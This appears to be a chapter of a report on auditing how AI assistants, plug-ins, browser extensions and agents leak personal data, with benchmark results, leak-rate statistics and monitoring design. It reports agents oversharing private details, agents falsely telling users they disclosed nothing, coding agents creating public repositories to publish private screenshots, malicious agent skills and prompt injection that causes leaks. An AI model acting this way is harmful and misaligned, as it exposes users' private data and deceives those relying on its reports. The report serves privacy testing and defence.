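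Carrillo and colleagues compared each GPT's parameters with the policies for its Actions. The policies covered everything for 15% of GPTs. For 43% they were incomplete or vague, and for 38% they were missing, inaccessible or did not mention the data concerned. The software could not process the rest. The 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of those 792 GPTs had no personal parameters to disclose. Only the other 39 asked for personal information and had policies that fully disclosed it. Of the GPTs that could take the whole conversation, fewer than one in 100 had a policy that disclosed this.

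Both teams used software to read the policies, and it made mistakes. In a manual check of Wu and colleagues' results, about one in seven of the reported inconsistencies was a false alarm. An error rate that size would not change the general finding.

### What browser assistants sent

A browser assistant is an extension that adds a chatbot to every page the user visits. It can read pages she has logged in to, such as her medical records. Its requests leave from her browser, so a tester can capture them much as they would capture a health app's traffic.

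*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested ten popular Chrome extensions: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, Wiseone, TinaMind and Copilot. The researchers visited 20 websites with each extension and used a proxy to decrypt the traffic. Ten of the websites were public, such as CNN, Wikipedia and Amazon, and ten were private, including a university health portal, Gmail, the bank Chase and the US tax authority's refund page. On each website, they asked the extension to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

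Several extensions sent the contents of a medical record from the health portal to their own servers. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax website. The researchers observed less going to trackers:

| Extension | Tracking service | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Google Analytics | The user's exact question, with user and chat identifiers |
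| Sider | Google Analytics | User and chat identifiers |
| TinaMind | Google Analytics, through Google's main domain | User and chat identifiers |
| Harpa and MaxAI | Mixpanel | Addresses of the pages the user visited |

TinaMind's route matters because Google's cookies for its main domain could connect the data to the user's Google account.

Only some of these transmissions are leaks. The user had asked for a summary of a medical record, and an extension usually can't produce one without sending the record's text to a server. The extension did not have to send her question to Google Analytics to answer it, so that was a leak. Sending the social security number was also a leak, because the summary did not require it.

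Perplexity sent its server only the page's address, and the server then fetched the page. The server was not logged in as the user, so it could not retrieve her medical record. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' summary of the research, calls Perplexity the most private assistant in the study. This design also means that the assistant can't summarise private pages.

Nine of the ten extensions sent questions to their own servers, which could then contact a company such as OpenAI to produce an answer. The proxy could not record that second request.

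### Plug-ins and agent skills in 2026

The GPT audits used data from 2024, and plug-ins have changed a lot since. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT's current directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May 4, 2026. Each app is an MCP server, and all the apps a user calls in one chat share that chat's context.

Many more MCP servers are available elsewhere. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 414,733 listings from MCP marketplaces, although the same server can appear in several. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites research by Stein in which tools that change something, rather than only look up information, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Some of these tools send messages or create calendar entries, for which the model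 often has to write free text.

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found that 12.4% had a path by which private information could reach a log, an outside request or the reply to the assistant. The information was often a password or access key that a developer had included while debugging. The rate of leaks to third parties may be lower, because a password in a log on the user's own computer may never leave it. A tester should still record a plug-in's replies, because anything in a reply enters the model's context, and the model could then send it to another plug-in.

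None of these figures shows what assistants send in ordinary use. The marketplace counts include servers that few people may have connected to an assistant. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that records which software projects are set up to use which servers, warns against treating a configured connection as actual use. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that public code gives a biased picture of the servers people run. Its search of 11 kinds of sources confirmed 640 live servers on the internet, far fewer than the marketplaces list.

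Agent skills are harder to audit from what they declare. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which examined 6,309 skills, reports that a skill can use whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. The standard format lets a developer list tools that the agent may use without asking, but doesn't require a list of everything the skill can do. As a result, most of a skill's powers aren't declared anywhere a user could check before installing it.

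A tester can instead run the skill on an isolated computer and monitor its connections. Because this takes time, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in one marketplace. This is worth doing because some skills are deliberately harmful. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which had harmless descriptions that hid their purpose. Some intercepted every message from the user. One, described as a tool for analysing shares, routed the user's requests through a server the attacker controlled.

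### What providers now require of plug-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic review plug-ins before listing them in their directories. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit fields for the full conversation or for background information that might be useful later. Developers may not collect passwords or protected health information, and plug-ins may not show advertisements. The Actions that Wu and colleagues found showing advertisements or collecting passwords in 2024 would break these rules.

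Anthropic's Software Directory Policy has similar rules. A plug-in may take only the data it needs from the user's context, and must not collect extra conversation data, even for its own logs. It also must not extract data from Claude's memory or chat history. Anthropic says it continues to review plug-ins after listing them.

Some of the requirements are easy to check. Anthropic requires labels showing Claude whether a tool only reads data or could destroy it, and missing labels account for 30% of rejections. Only 325 of the 1,856 MCP tools mentioned earlier had any such labels, so the directory's standard is higher than common practice.

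Conversations are harder for reviewers to predict. Wang and colleagues found that some ChatGPT apps assemble messages while running, often from data on the developer's server, and send them to the model. A reviewer who reads the app's code before publication can't know what the app will request in those messages or what the model will put in a free-text field for each user.

### Testing the pharmacy finder

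A tester could check the pharmacy's tool by building a copy with the same declaration, as Carrillo and colleagues did. The model should treat the copy much like the original, because what it sends depends largely on the declaration and the conversation. The tester would then connect the copy to a new account and add an invented medical record that mentions gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy.

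For each call, she records the user's request, everything else she knows to be in the context, the declaration, the value of each parameter and the reply. She also notes whether the assistant asked for approval, what it showed the user first, and whether the user was signed in to the pharmacy, which would attach any diagnosis to a named customer. Her log might look like this:

| Run | User's request | "postcode" | "reason" | Leak? |
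|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pharmacy near BS1 that is open now | BS1 | Blank | No |
| 2 | Same as run 1 | BS1 | Needs a pharmacy that is open now | No |
| 3 | Same as run 1 | BS1 | Pregnant, has gestational diabetes | Yes |
| 4 | A pharmacy near BS1 that sells glucose test strips | BS1 | Needs glucose test strips | No |
| 5 | Same as run 4 | BS1 | Test strips for gestational diabetes | Yes, as to the diagnosis |

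In run 4, the pharmacy could guess that the user has diabetes, but it needs to know about the test strips to answer her question. In run 5, the diagnosis would not help find a shop.

A search of the log for "gestational diabetes" would miss a reason worded as "expecting, and watching her blood sugar". The tester could plant a canary in the record, such as an invented clinic name, to catch direct copying, but she would still have to read the other entries to find facts the model had reworded.

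OpenAI's reviewers might object to the "postcode" field sooner than to the "reason" field. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid asking for locations in a tool's fields and instead get them through a separate channel that the assistant's software controls. Developers may include a short field for the user's purpose if it clearly improves the result. The "reason" field might qualify, and the pharmacy could then receive health information it never meant to collect.

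If the pharmacy replaced "reason" with a fixed list of choices, such as "open now" and "wheelchair access", and the software rejected any other value, the tester could rule out a diagnosis in that field by reading the declaration alone. With free text, she would need many more than five runs to estimate how often the field would contain a diagnosis.

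## Measuring what the model itself decides to send

A test of a health app on one phone holds for everyone with the same version, because the same code sends the same data when given the same input. So if the app sends nothing when the tester records a headache, she can expect it to send nothing when other users record one.

According to Rijo, the IMDEA team relied on this reasoning when it analysed each combination of settings on the chat services only once, after pilot runs gave consistent results. Because a model writes an assistant's calendar entries, one clean entry is much weaker evidence.

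### What changes when a model writes the request

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. For a given calendar entry, "hospital visit" may be the most likely description and "gestational diabetes follow-up" a rare one. A user can get the rare description without doing anything different from users who get the common one.

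Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable continuation. But Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *AskWearables* that outputs vary even then, because of rounding in the calculations and the way servers process requests in batches. They tested AI agents, assistants that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, on questions about data from fitness trackers and similar devices.

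Even perfectly repeatable output would not solve the problem, because what the model writes depends on its whole context. Two women who type the same request have different saved memories, medical records and earlier messages, so a test with one woman's context doesn't cover the other's. Kodathala and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate disclosures became more common as the number of entries in the context grew. A tester's new account, with nothing in its memory, may therefore leak less than an account someone has used for a year.

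How often a model leaks personal information also depends on the software that runs it. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 936 tasks in two agent programs. The model leaked personal information on 32.5% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and on 43.6% in OpenClaw.

Outsiders write some of the model's context, such as web pages and plug-in replies. This text may change from day to day, and it can influence what the model sends to the next plug-in even if nobody intended that.

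Finally, a provider can replace the model on its servers without changing the phone app's version number. A health-app tester can record that number to identify the code she tested, but the model behind an assistant may have changed by the following week under the same number. Models also differ a great deal in how often they leak. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46.2%.

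### Apps can also change without an update

Apps are less uniform than this contrast suggests. A developer can switch features on and off from its own server, test a new tracker on a tenth of its users, or display web pages that change whenever the website does. An SDK may load new settings or code from the company that made it. In the IMDEA tests, according to Rijo, web pages displayed inside the apps accounted for 98% of the distinct addresses that Grok's Android app contacted and 91% of those that Perplexity's contacted. Many of the addresses these apps contact could therefore change without an app update.

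So the results of a health-app audit also apply only to the settings tested and the date of the test. The same limit applies to audits of an assistant's website and phone app, although these may change more often than a pill reminder does.

The difference is larger for text that a model writes. An app with ten on-off settings has 1,024 combinations, which would be tedious to test, but each has a fixed result, and the auditor can read the code to see which settings affect the tracker. If no path in the code passes the diagnosis to the analytics firm, changing a setting won't create one.

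Nobody can yet read a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to find out whether some context would lead the model to put a diagnosis in a calendar entry. A tester has to run the assistant many times and count how often this happens.

### What 300 clean runs can show

If a tester runs the pharmacy finder 300 times and sees no leak, the true leak rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than one time in 20, so statisticians would call 1% the 95% upper bound on the leak rate.

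If no leaks appear in testing, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The last column below applies it to a service that handles 10 million conversations a day. That is not an extreme figure, since more than 40 million people a day were consulting ChatGPT about their health in January 2026.

| Runs without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day the bound allows |
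|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the leak rate, not an estimate of it. An assistant that passed 300 runs may never leak, but the test can't distinguish it from one that leaks 50,000 times a day.

Small tests can't rank models that rarely leak. When Kodathala and colleagues put a person's full wearable record in the context, GPT-6.2 Astra leaked in none of 20 privacy runs and Claude Fable 5.2 leaked in one of 20. The upper bounds on their leak rates are about 14% and 22%, so a difference of one leak is almost no evidence about which model is safer. The test was large enough to show that many other models do worse, because the leak rate across all the models was 55%.

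An agent may make many calls for one task, and each call adds to the risk of a leak. If each call has a 0.5% chance of leaking and the calls are independent, the chance that none of 20 calls leaks is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 9.5%.

But calls in the same conversation probably aren't independent, because they share a context. Suppose most leaks happen because the model decides early on to tell everyone it contacts about the pregnancy. Then, at the same average leak rate per call, fewer conversations would contain leaks, but each of those would contain several.

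Three million runs would take about five weeks at one run per second. A provider could do many at once, but an outside tester with an ordinary account could not. Someone would also have to check the results, and researchers usually use another model for this. If that model wrongly flagged one clean run in 1,000, people would have to read 3,000 false alarms. Missed leaks would be worse, because they would make the bound too low.

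All these calculations assume that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. If the tester repeats one request for a pharmacy 300 times, the 1% bound applies to that request in that context. It doesn't cover a user who asks for a pharmacy after an hour of discussing her miscarriage. Providers could draw a representative sample from their own logs, but outsiders have to guess what people ask.

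### How researchers test for oversharing

To test for oversharing, researchers give an agent a task along with more personal information than the task requires. They then check whether the agent sends any of the extra information to someone who shouldn't have it. Nobody attacks the agent or asks it for the extra information.

PrivacyLens, an early example published by Shao and colleagues in 2024, gave models invented records of an agent's work and examined the single action they took next. Kodathala and colleagues report that two strong models of the time leaked private information in about 26% and 39% of cases, even when told to protect privacy.

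Later researchers have kept PrivacyLens's scoring question. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) gives a judge model the agent's action and one secret, and the model outputs yes or no for whether the action reveals all or part of the secret. Three models judge each secret separately, and a task counts as a leak if at least two output yes for the same secret.

Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, had agents use working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a service where programmers share code. They wrote 246 tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to comment on a proposed code change and supplies a chat with a colleague. The chat covers the code but also mentions the colleague's upcoming absence. The agent posted a comment that mentioned the absence.

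The researchers ran most evaluations three times and averaged the results. When the agents could see the pages as images, the leak rate ranged from about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. The lower rates are hard to interpret because none of the agents completed even half the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck before it reaches the comment box can't leak anything there.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether sharing each piece of information would be acceptable. They concluded that the answers overstate how careful models are when they act. This is true of GPT-4o, which gave the privacy-protecting answer about 92% of the time but avoided leaks in only 64% of tasks.

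The evidence for the other models is weaker than it appears in the article. In its comparison, the agents' privacy scores are identical to their task-completion scores, apparently by mistake. Based on the privacy scores in the main results, GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well in its answers and its actions, and the two Llama models leaked less in their actions than their answers predicted. Asking a model what it would do is therefore an unreliable test, which can overstate or understate how much the model leaks.

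### How often current agents overshare

Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents in 2026, and each completed more than 90% of its tasks. These agents therefore had more opportunities to leak data than the AgentDAM agents did. The 936 tasks covered 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, an agent preparing an update on a job candidate found a background check and passed it to the hiring manager, who did not need it.

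The researchers decided what each agent should keep private in several steps. They chose items from a fixed list of 39 types of information, then had a model judge each item from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They kept an item only if all three viewpoints rejected sharing it, and also checked it against a privacy law. The agents did not see these rules. Each of the 12 agents attempted every task five times, and these are eight of the results:

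| Model and agent program | Tasks completed | Tasks that leaked in the first run | Tasks that leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
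| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates come from tasks designed and selected to produce leaks, so they don't mean that Claude Opus 5 leaks in a third of the tasks people give it. The researchers wrote the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could understand on its own. They then tried the tasks on another agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept only those on which it leaked. Selecting tasks this way will produce high rates for other agents too.

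The same caution applies to the 117 scenarios that Goel and Gurevych used to test 15 agents. They generated the scenarios with software that repeatedly altered everyday requests and favoured versions in which a trial agent both finished the task and leaked data. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked data in more than half the scenarios. Goel and Gurevych advise using these rates to compare agents rather than to estimate how often agents leak data in real use.

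In both tests, some agents that completed similar numbers of tasks leaked at very different rates. In Goel and Gurevych's test, Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything it was supposed to in 81% of scenarios and Grok 4.3 in 79%, but Claude leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Grok in 91.5%. An agent can also have a low leak rate because it refuses many tasks. One agent leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

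The repeated runs in Guo and colleagues' experiment show that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaks much more readily on some tasks than on others. If every task had carried the same 32.5% chance of a leak, about 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five independent runs, but only 46% did. A tester with a limited budget will therefore usually learn more by trying many different situations than by repeating a few. She still needs some repeats, because a single run of each task would have missed nearly 30% of the tasks that leaked at some point.

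### What agents reveal, and where

The 12 agents in Guo and colleagues' experiment protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke health-privacy rules less often than general privacy rules. This is only partly reassuring for someone who is pregnant, since a preference for no raw fish at a restaurant can reveal as much as a medical record.

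*ToolMinimize* (2026) reports less favourable results for health data. Tool calls in its tests contained about 3.7 unnecessary sensitive items on average, and health details appeared in every subject area, including travel and finance. These results may be compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, because *ToolMinimize* counted individual items in each call, while Guo and colleagues counted the protected items that reached the wrong recipient.

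Agents leak most when they have to write a lot. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 AgentDAM tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Many plug-ins ask for this kind of writing. *ArguShield* (2026) cites Shayesteh and Wilson, who found at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context", in 36.9% of 2,344 descriptions of GPT Actions.

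Short optional fields can also cause leaks. For *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation Android apps for services such as medical appointments and gave agents 300 tasks to do in them. Because the researchers controlled the apps, they could record everything an agent typed, even in a form it never submitted. They placed optional questions among the required ones, such as a date of birth between a phone number and a gender, and added boxes for entering the phone number again to get "Priority Scheduling".

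Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks, but only 47.2% with an acceptable privacy score. Qwen 3.5 Plus completed fewer tasks (76%), but slightly more with an acceptable score (47.6%). The most persistent fault across the five models was filling in optional personal fields. The cut-off for an acceptable score was a practical choice, so the exact percentages matter less than the large gap between completing a task and completing it without giving away extra data.

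An agent can reveal a fact without typing it. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy glucose test strips, and her emails mention a recent divorce. The agent could search only for "glucose test strips" but then click a filter labelled "Recently Divorced", revealing the divorce to the shop. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models in two agent programs on the live websites of Amazon and eBay. Over 1,080 runs, they counted five times as much oversharing through clicks and scrolling as through text.

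The models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) were already old when the paper was published, and agents on shopping sites may click far more often than they type, which would explain some of the difference. But the finding shows a gap in the usual method, because a tester who searches an agent's messages for the word "divorced" could miss the click, even though the shop and any tracker on the page can record it.

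The agent's own account isn't reliable either. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which a website could work out a secret from what an agent did there. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal details. One agent chose a help page based on the user's subscription and opened the guide for Premium customers, a request that the website logged. The agent then told the user that it had not shared the name of her plan.

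### Agents that published screenshots

In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that agents had been publishing private material in ordinary use. Its report, *PixelLeak*, describes more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. The images included a utility company's billing records and a screen for withdrawing money from a named client's account.

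The developers' requests were generally harmless: they asked an agent to change part of a program's appearance and attach screenshots so that colleagues could check the result. GitHub lets people attach images through a web browser, but the agents used text commands, which had no way to attach them. So some agents put the screenshots in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and linked to them from the private repository.

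Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5, using a version of Minesweeper. The agent explained that reviewers would not see images stored in the private project, and that it was supposed to leave only one file there. "So I created a new public repo," it wrote. The new repo met both conditions and made the images available to everyone.

The evidence for the incident comes only from Glow, which has a commercial interest because it sells security products. Glow did not name the organisations. The news report *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) repeats Glow's figures without independently checking them. The laboratory example makes the explanation plausible, but Glow does not say how many times it ran the test. It also does not say how many screenshots agents handled safely, so nobody can calculate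 a leak rate from the 13,000 images.

Agents did not make all the decisions. Developers at about a third of the organisations were running gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for reviewers. At several large companies the agent had found gitshot, but elsewhere a person may have chosen it.

At one software company, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task, and they went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Because one agent's solution became an instruction for the rest, treating each agent's behaviour as an independent trial would badly underestimate the chance of so many uploads.

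The incident would also have been hard to predict from a list of permissions or plug-ins. The agents were allowed to use GitHub, and the leak happened because they chose a public location there. In 93% of cases, the images were in an employee's personal account, where the company's security staff were unlikely to look. Programs that search for leaked secrets often didn't help because they read text rather than images.

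An assistant with access to medical records could face a similar obstacle. If a user asks it to send a scan to her doctor and the clinic's message form accepts only text, it might upload the scan somewhere public and send the link. A test in which the form accepts attachments would not reveal this behavior.

### When someone else chooses the text

So far, nobody was trying to manipulate the agents discussed. One way to manipulate an agent is prompt injection, in which a web page, file or message contains text that the model treats as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that an attacker might want something as simple as influencing what an agent buys, or might want the agent to "fetch and leak private data, such as sensitive information from your ...".

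Injected text can make many models leak data. In the wearable-data experiment by Kodathala and colleagues, it led to leaks in 72% of runs in which the model had the person's whole record in its context. That figure combines results from small models and some of the most capable ones, so it is a poor estimate for any particular assistant. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that text on a manipulated website can also make web agents disclose information they have gathered from their users' other sources.

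A 95% bound from ordinary conversations doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the bound assumes they are drawn at random. Suppose that one web page in a billion contains wording that makes an assistant reveal a diagnosis every time. Three million runs on randomly chosen pages would almost certainly miss the wording, and the tester would correctly report a leak rate below one in a million. An attacker who discovered the wording could put it on a page that many patients visit, and the leak rate among those visitors could approach 100%.

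Testers can try known attacks, count how many succeed, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. One successful attack proves that the assistant is vulnerable, but a long series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because an attacker can keep altering the text until one version works and then use that version against other people.

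## Monitoring live use and tracing data that is passed on

A tester chooses which conversations to try, so she may miss the ones that leak data. Monitoring an assistant in use avoids this problem because it covers whatever people ask. It can also catch changes made between tests, such as a new model or tracker. But whoever does the monitoring has to see the data leave and recognise a leak among millions of ordinary requests. Even then, the first recipient may pass the data on to other companies.

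### Who can see data leave

Four parties could monitor an assistant: the user, her employer, the provider and the company that receives the data.

With suitable software, a user can see the same traffic from her phone or computer that a tester can. This includes requests to trackers, but not tool calls that start on the provider's servers.

An employer can see the same requests for all its staff if their computers connect to the internet through its gateway. By adding its own certificate authority to those computers, the employer can decrypt the traffic as a tester would and record what people type. It can also route some plug-in calls through a logging gateway. This monitoring creates another privacy problem, because an employer may learn that an employee is pregnant from what she asks the assistant.

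The provider is best placed to monitor tool calls because it has the user's request, the rest of the context and the text the model wrote. It can check, for example, whether a booking service needed a user's diagnosis. It may know less about the trackers on its own website, because their requests go straight from the user's browser to the tracking company.

The recipient sees only the data it receives, usually without the request that led to it, so it often can't tell whether the user wanted to share a fact. But only the recipient can see what it does with the data afterwards.

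| Who is monitoring | Trackers on the page | Tool calls from the provider's servers | Forwarding by the provider | What the recipient does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Only what the assistant displays | No | No |
| Employer | Yes, on devices it manages | Only calls through its own gateway | No | No |
| Provider | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recipient | What reaches it | What reaches it | What reaches it | Yes |

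Suppose an assistant sends a diagnosis to a booking service, which sells it to an advertiser. The assistant's provider can see the first transfer and the booking service can see both, but neither appears in the traffic from the user's phone.

### Logs that users can read

Apple's App Privacy Report, introduced in December 2021, lets iPhone users monitor their apps without special equipment. Once a user turns it on, it lists each app's activity over the past seven days, including when the app accessed her location or contacts and which domains it contacted. The user of a period tracker could see in a minute or two that it had contacted Facebook, but not what it had sent, because the report leaves out the contents of the messages.

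The same report is less useful for monitoring an assistant. It would list the provider's domain and any trackers in the app, but not a pharmacy plug-in, because the phone never contacts the pharmacy. An equivalent for tool calls would have to come from the provider and list each plug-in, the time of the call and the text the model sent.

Claude lets users expand a tool call in a conversation to read the request and the reply, and ChatGPT has shown similar details in its developer mode. But no major assistant appears to combine the calls from all conversations into one report, so a user who wanted to know which companies had received her diagnosis that week would have to open every conversation and check every call.

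Such a report would be more informative than Apple's because it would include the contents, but less independent. Apple's operating system records what other companies' apps do, whereas an assistant's provider would report on its own software. The software that sends the calls would also have to produce the report, since agents often wrongly tell users in their summaries that they disclosed nothing.

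### Recognising a leak in outgoing text

A provider that records every tool call still needs a way to find the leaks. The simplest method is exact matching, in which the monitor searches each outgoing call for listed sensitive details about the user, such as her name, diagnosis and patient number. This rarely flags text that doesn't contain them, but it misses details the model has reworded.

Pattern matching finds text with a particular format, even if the monitor has no record of the specific value. For example, a patient number in England's National Health Service has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine. Only about one in 11 random ten-digit numbers passes this check, so the monitor can ignore most ten-digit order numbers. This method doesn't work for information without a fixed format, such as the fact that a user is pregnant.

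A model-based classifier reads the text and estimates whether it reveals something sensitive. It can recognise a paraphrase, and it may recognise facts that the recipient would have to infer:

| Text in the tool call | Exact matching | Pattern matching | Model-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow-up for gestational diabetes" | Detected | Missed | Probably detected |
| "NHS number 943 476 5919" | Detected if the number is listed | Detected | Probably detected |
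| "Expecting, and watching her blood sugar" | Missed | Missed | Probably detected |
| "No raw fish, soft cheese or wine for one guest" | Missed | Missed | Possibly detected |

The last message contains no medical term, but a restaurant could easily guess why the guest asked. Adding "raw fish" to the list of forbidden phrases would catch this message, but it would also flag bookings from people who just dislike sushi.

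Even a classifier that can interpret the message needs the user's request, and perhaps her records, because she may have told the assistant to pass on those instructions. This information improves its decisions but gives another system access to her medical history.

### Why most alarms are false when leaks are rare

Suppose an assistant makes 10 million tool calls a day and one in 100,000 leaks data. A monitor detects 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean calls. These figures are invented, but a monitor this accurate would be good.

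The monitor detects 95 of the 100 leaks each day and misses five. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 calls, or about 10,000. The provider therefore gets roughly 10,095 alarms a day, and only about one in 106 is real. If a reviewer spent a minute on each alarm, the provider would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to find the 95 leaks.

The same monitor works much better when leaks are common:

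| Leak rate | Leaks a day | Leaks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

As a provider fixes the common leaks, the alarms become less useful because a larger share of them are false. For half of the alarms to be real at the lowest leak rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 clean calls.

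A second monitor could check the alarms from the first. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, the remaining alarms would be about 90 leaks and only 10 false alarms. But the two models are likely to misclassify many of the same messages, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

If the provider watched only the daily total instead of checking individual alarms, it could easily miss a doubling in the number of leaks. The doubling would add only 95 alarms, and chance alone typically changes a total of this size by about 100 from one day to the next.

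These difficulties mostly concern text that a model writes. A provider can detect a new tracker more easily, because software can report any domain that the provider's pages have not contacted before.

### Monitors that store conversations

To investigate an alarm, a reviewer usually has to read part of the conversation. In the example above, reviewers would read parts of about 10,000 harmless conversations a day, and the provider would have to store them until a reviewer read them. An intruder who gained access to that store would find conversations that the monitor had selected because they looked sensitive.

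Stored conversations sometimes become public by mistake. Cybernews researchers found that the AI service 302.ai had left more than 144,000 chat logs in exposed online storage, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nobody has confirmed any misuse of the logs.

A monitor can also leak the data it handles. In November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax disclosed that its security monitor had copied web links from some users' prompts, stored them in a log and opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the affected requests included some marked Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to mean the provider doesn't routinely store a prompt or reply after processing it. If one of those links had led to a private medical scan, the monitor might have downloaded it.

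A provider can reduce these risks by keeping only the type of alarm and the destination, and deleting the text within days. But an investigator who later discovers a leak may then be unable to find out whom it affected.

### From third parties to fourth parties

Grundy and colleagues also tried to map where data from the 24 medicine apps they studied could go after third parties received it. These third parties advertised that they could share user data with 216 fourth parties, including technology and advertising companies, telecommunications firms and a credit reporting agency. Only three of the fourth parties belonged mainly to the health sector.

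The researchers then calculated how many transmissions of data each company in the combined network of 237 could receive. The median was three, but the best-connected company could have received 140. Data that seems harmless when one app sends it may reveal more to a company that can combine it with data from several other apps.

The researchers observed data going from the apps to the first recipients, but they did not observe any reaching the 216 fourth parties. That part of the map showed only possible routes. For example, an analytics firm might offer to export data to an advertising network, but the developer of a pill reminder might never have switched that feature on. The map could also omit real sharing, because a company that sells data has no obligation to name every buyer publicly.

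An auditor could draw a similar map for an assistant's plug-ins, starting with the supplier lists that many companies publish. The map would help the auditor decide whom to question, or which companies to watch for news of breaches. For example, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that intruders got into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and that the breach exposed some chats with the assistant in the note-taking app Notion. Many of the people who wrote them had probably never heard of Fireworks.

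### Forwarding by Claude and Grok

A provider can also send data directly from its own servers to advertisers. The IMDEA team found evidence of this on Claude and Grok, but could see only part of the data's route.

When a user of Claude's website accepted cookies, her browser reported certain events to a domain belonging to Anthropic. A configuration file listed 11 services that Anthropic's servers were to forward these events to, including services run by Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Reddit. The events carried details such as the user's email address, her subscription plan and the page's address. The settings for Meta's tracker allowed the email address but excluded the conversation's title.

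When a Grok user had accepted cookies, their browser sent an event to a tag-management server after the third message of a session. This type of server receives events from a website and distributes them to other companies. The event contained the conversation's title and full web address, along with the identifiers Meta and TikTok use to recognise a browser. The researchers reported that the server passed the event on to both companies.

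| | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic the browser could show | Events sent to Anthropic's own domain | Title, address and identifiers sent to the tag-management server |
| Setup the researchers reported | Forwarding to 11 services | Forwarding to Meta and TikTok |
| Traffic the browser could not show | Messages from Anthropic to those services | Messages from the server to Meta and TikTok |
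| When it operated | After the user accepted cookies | After the user accepted cookies |

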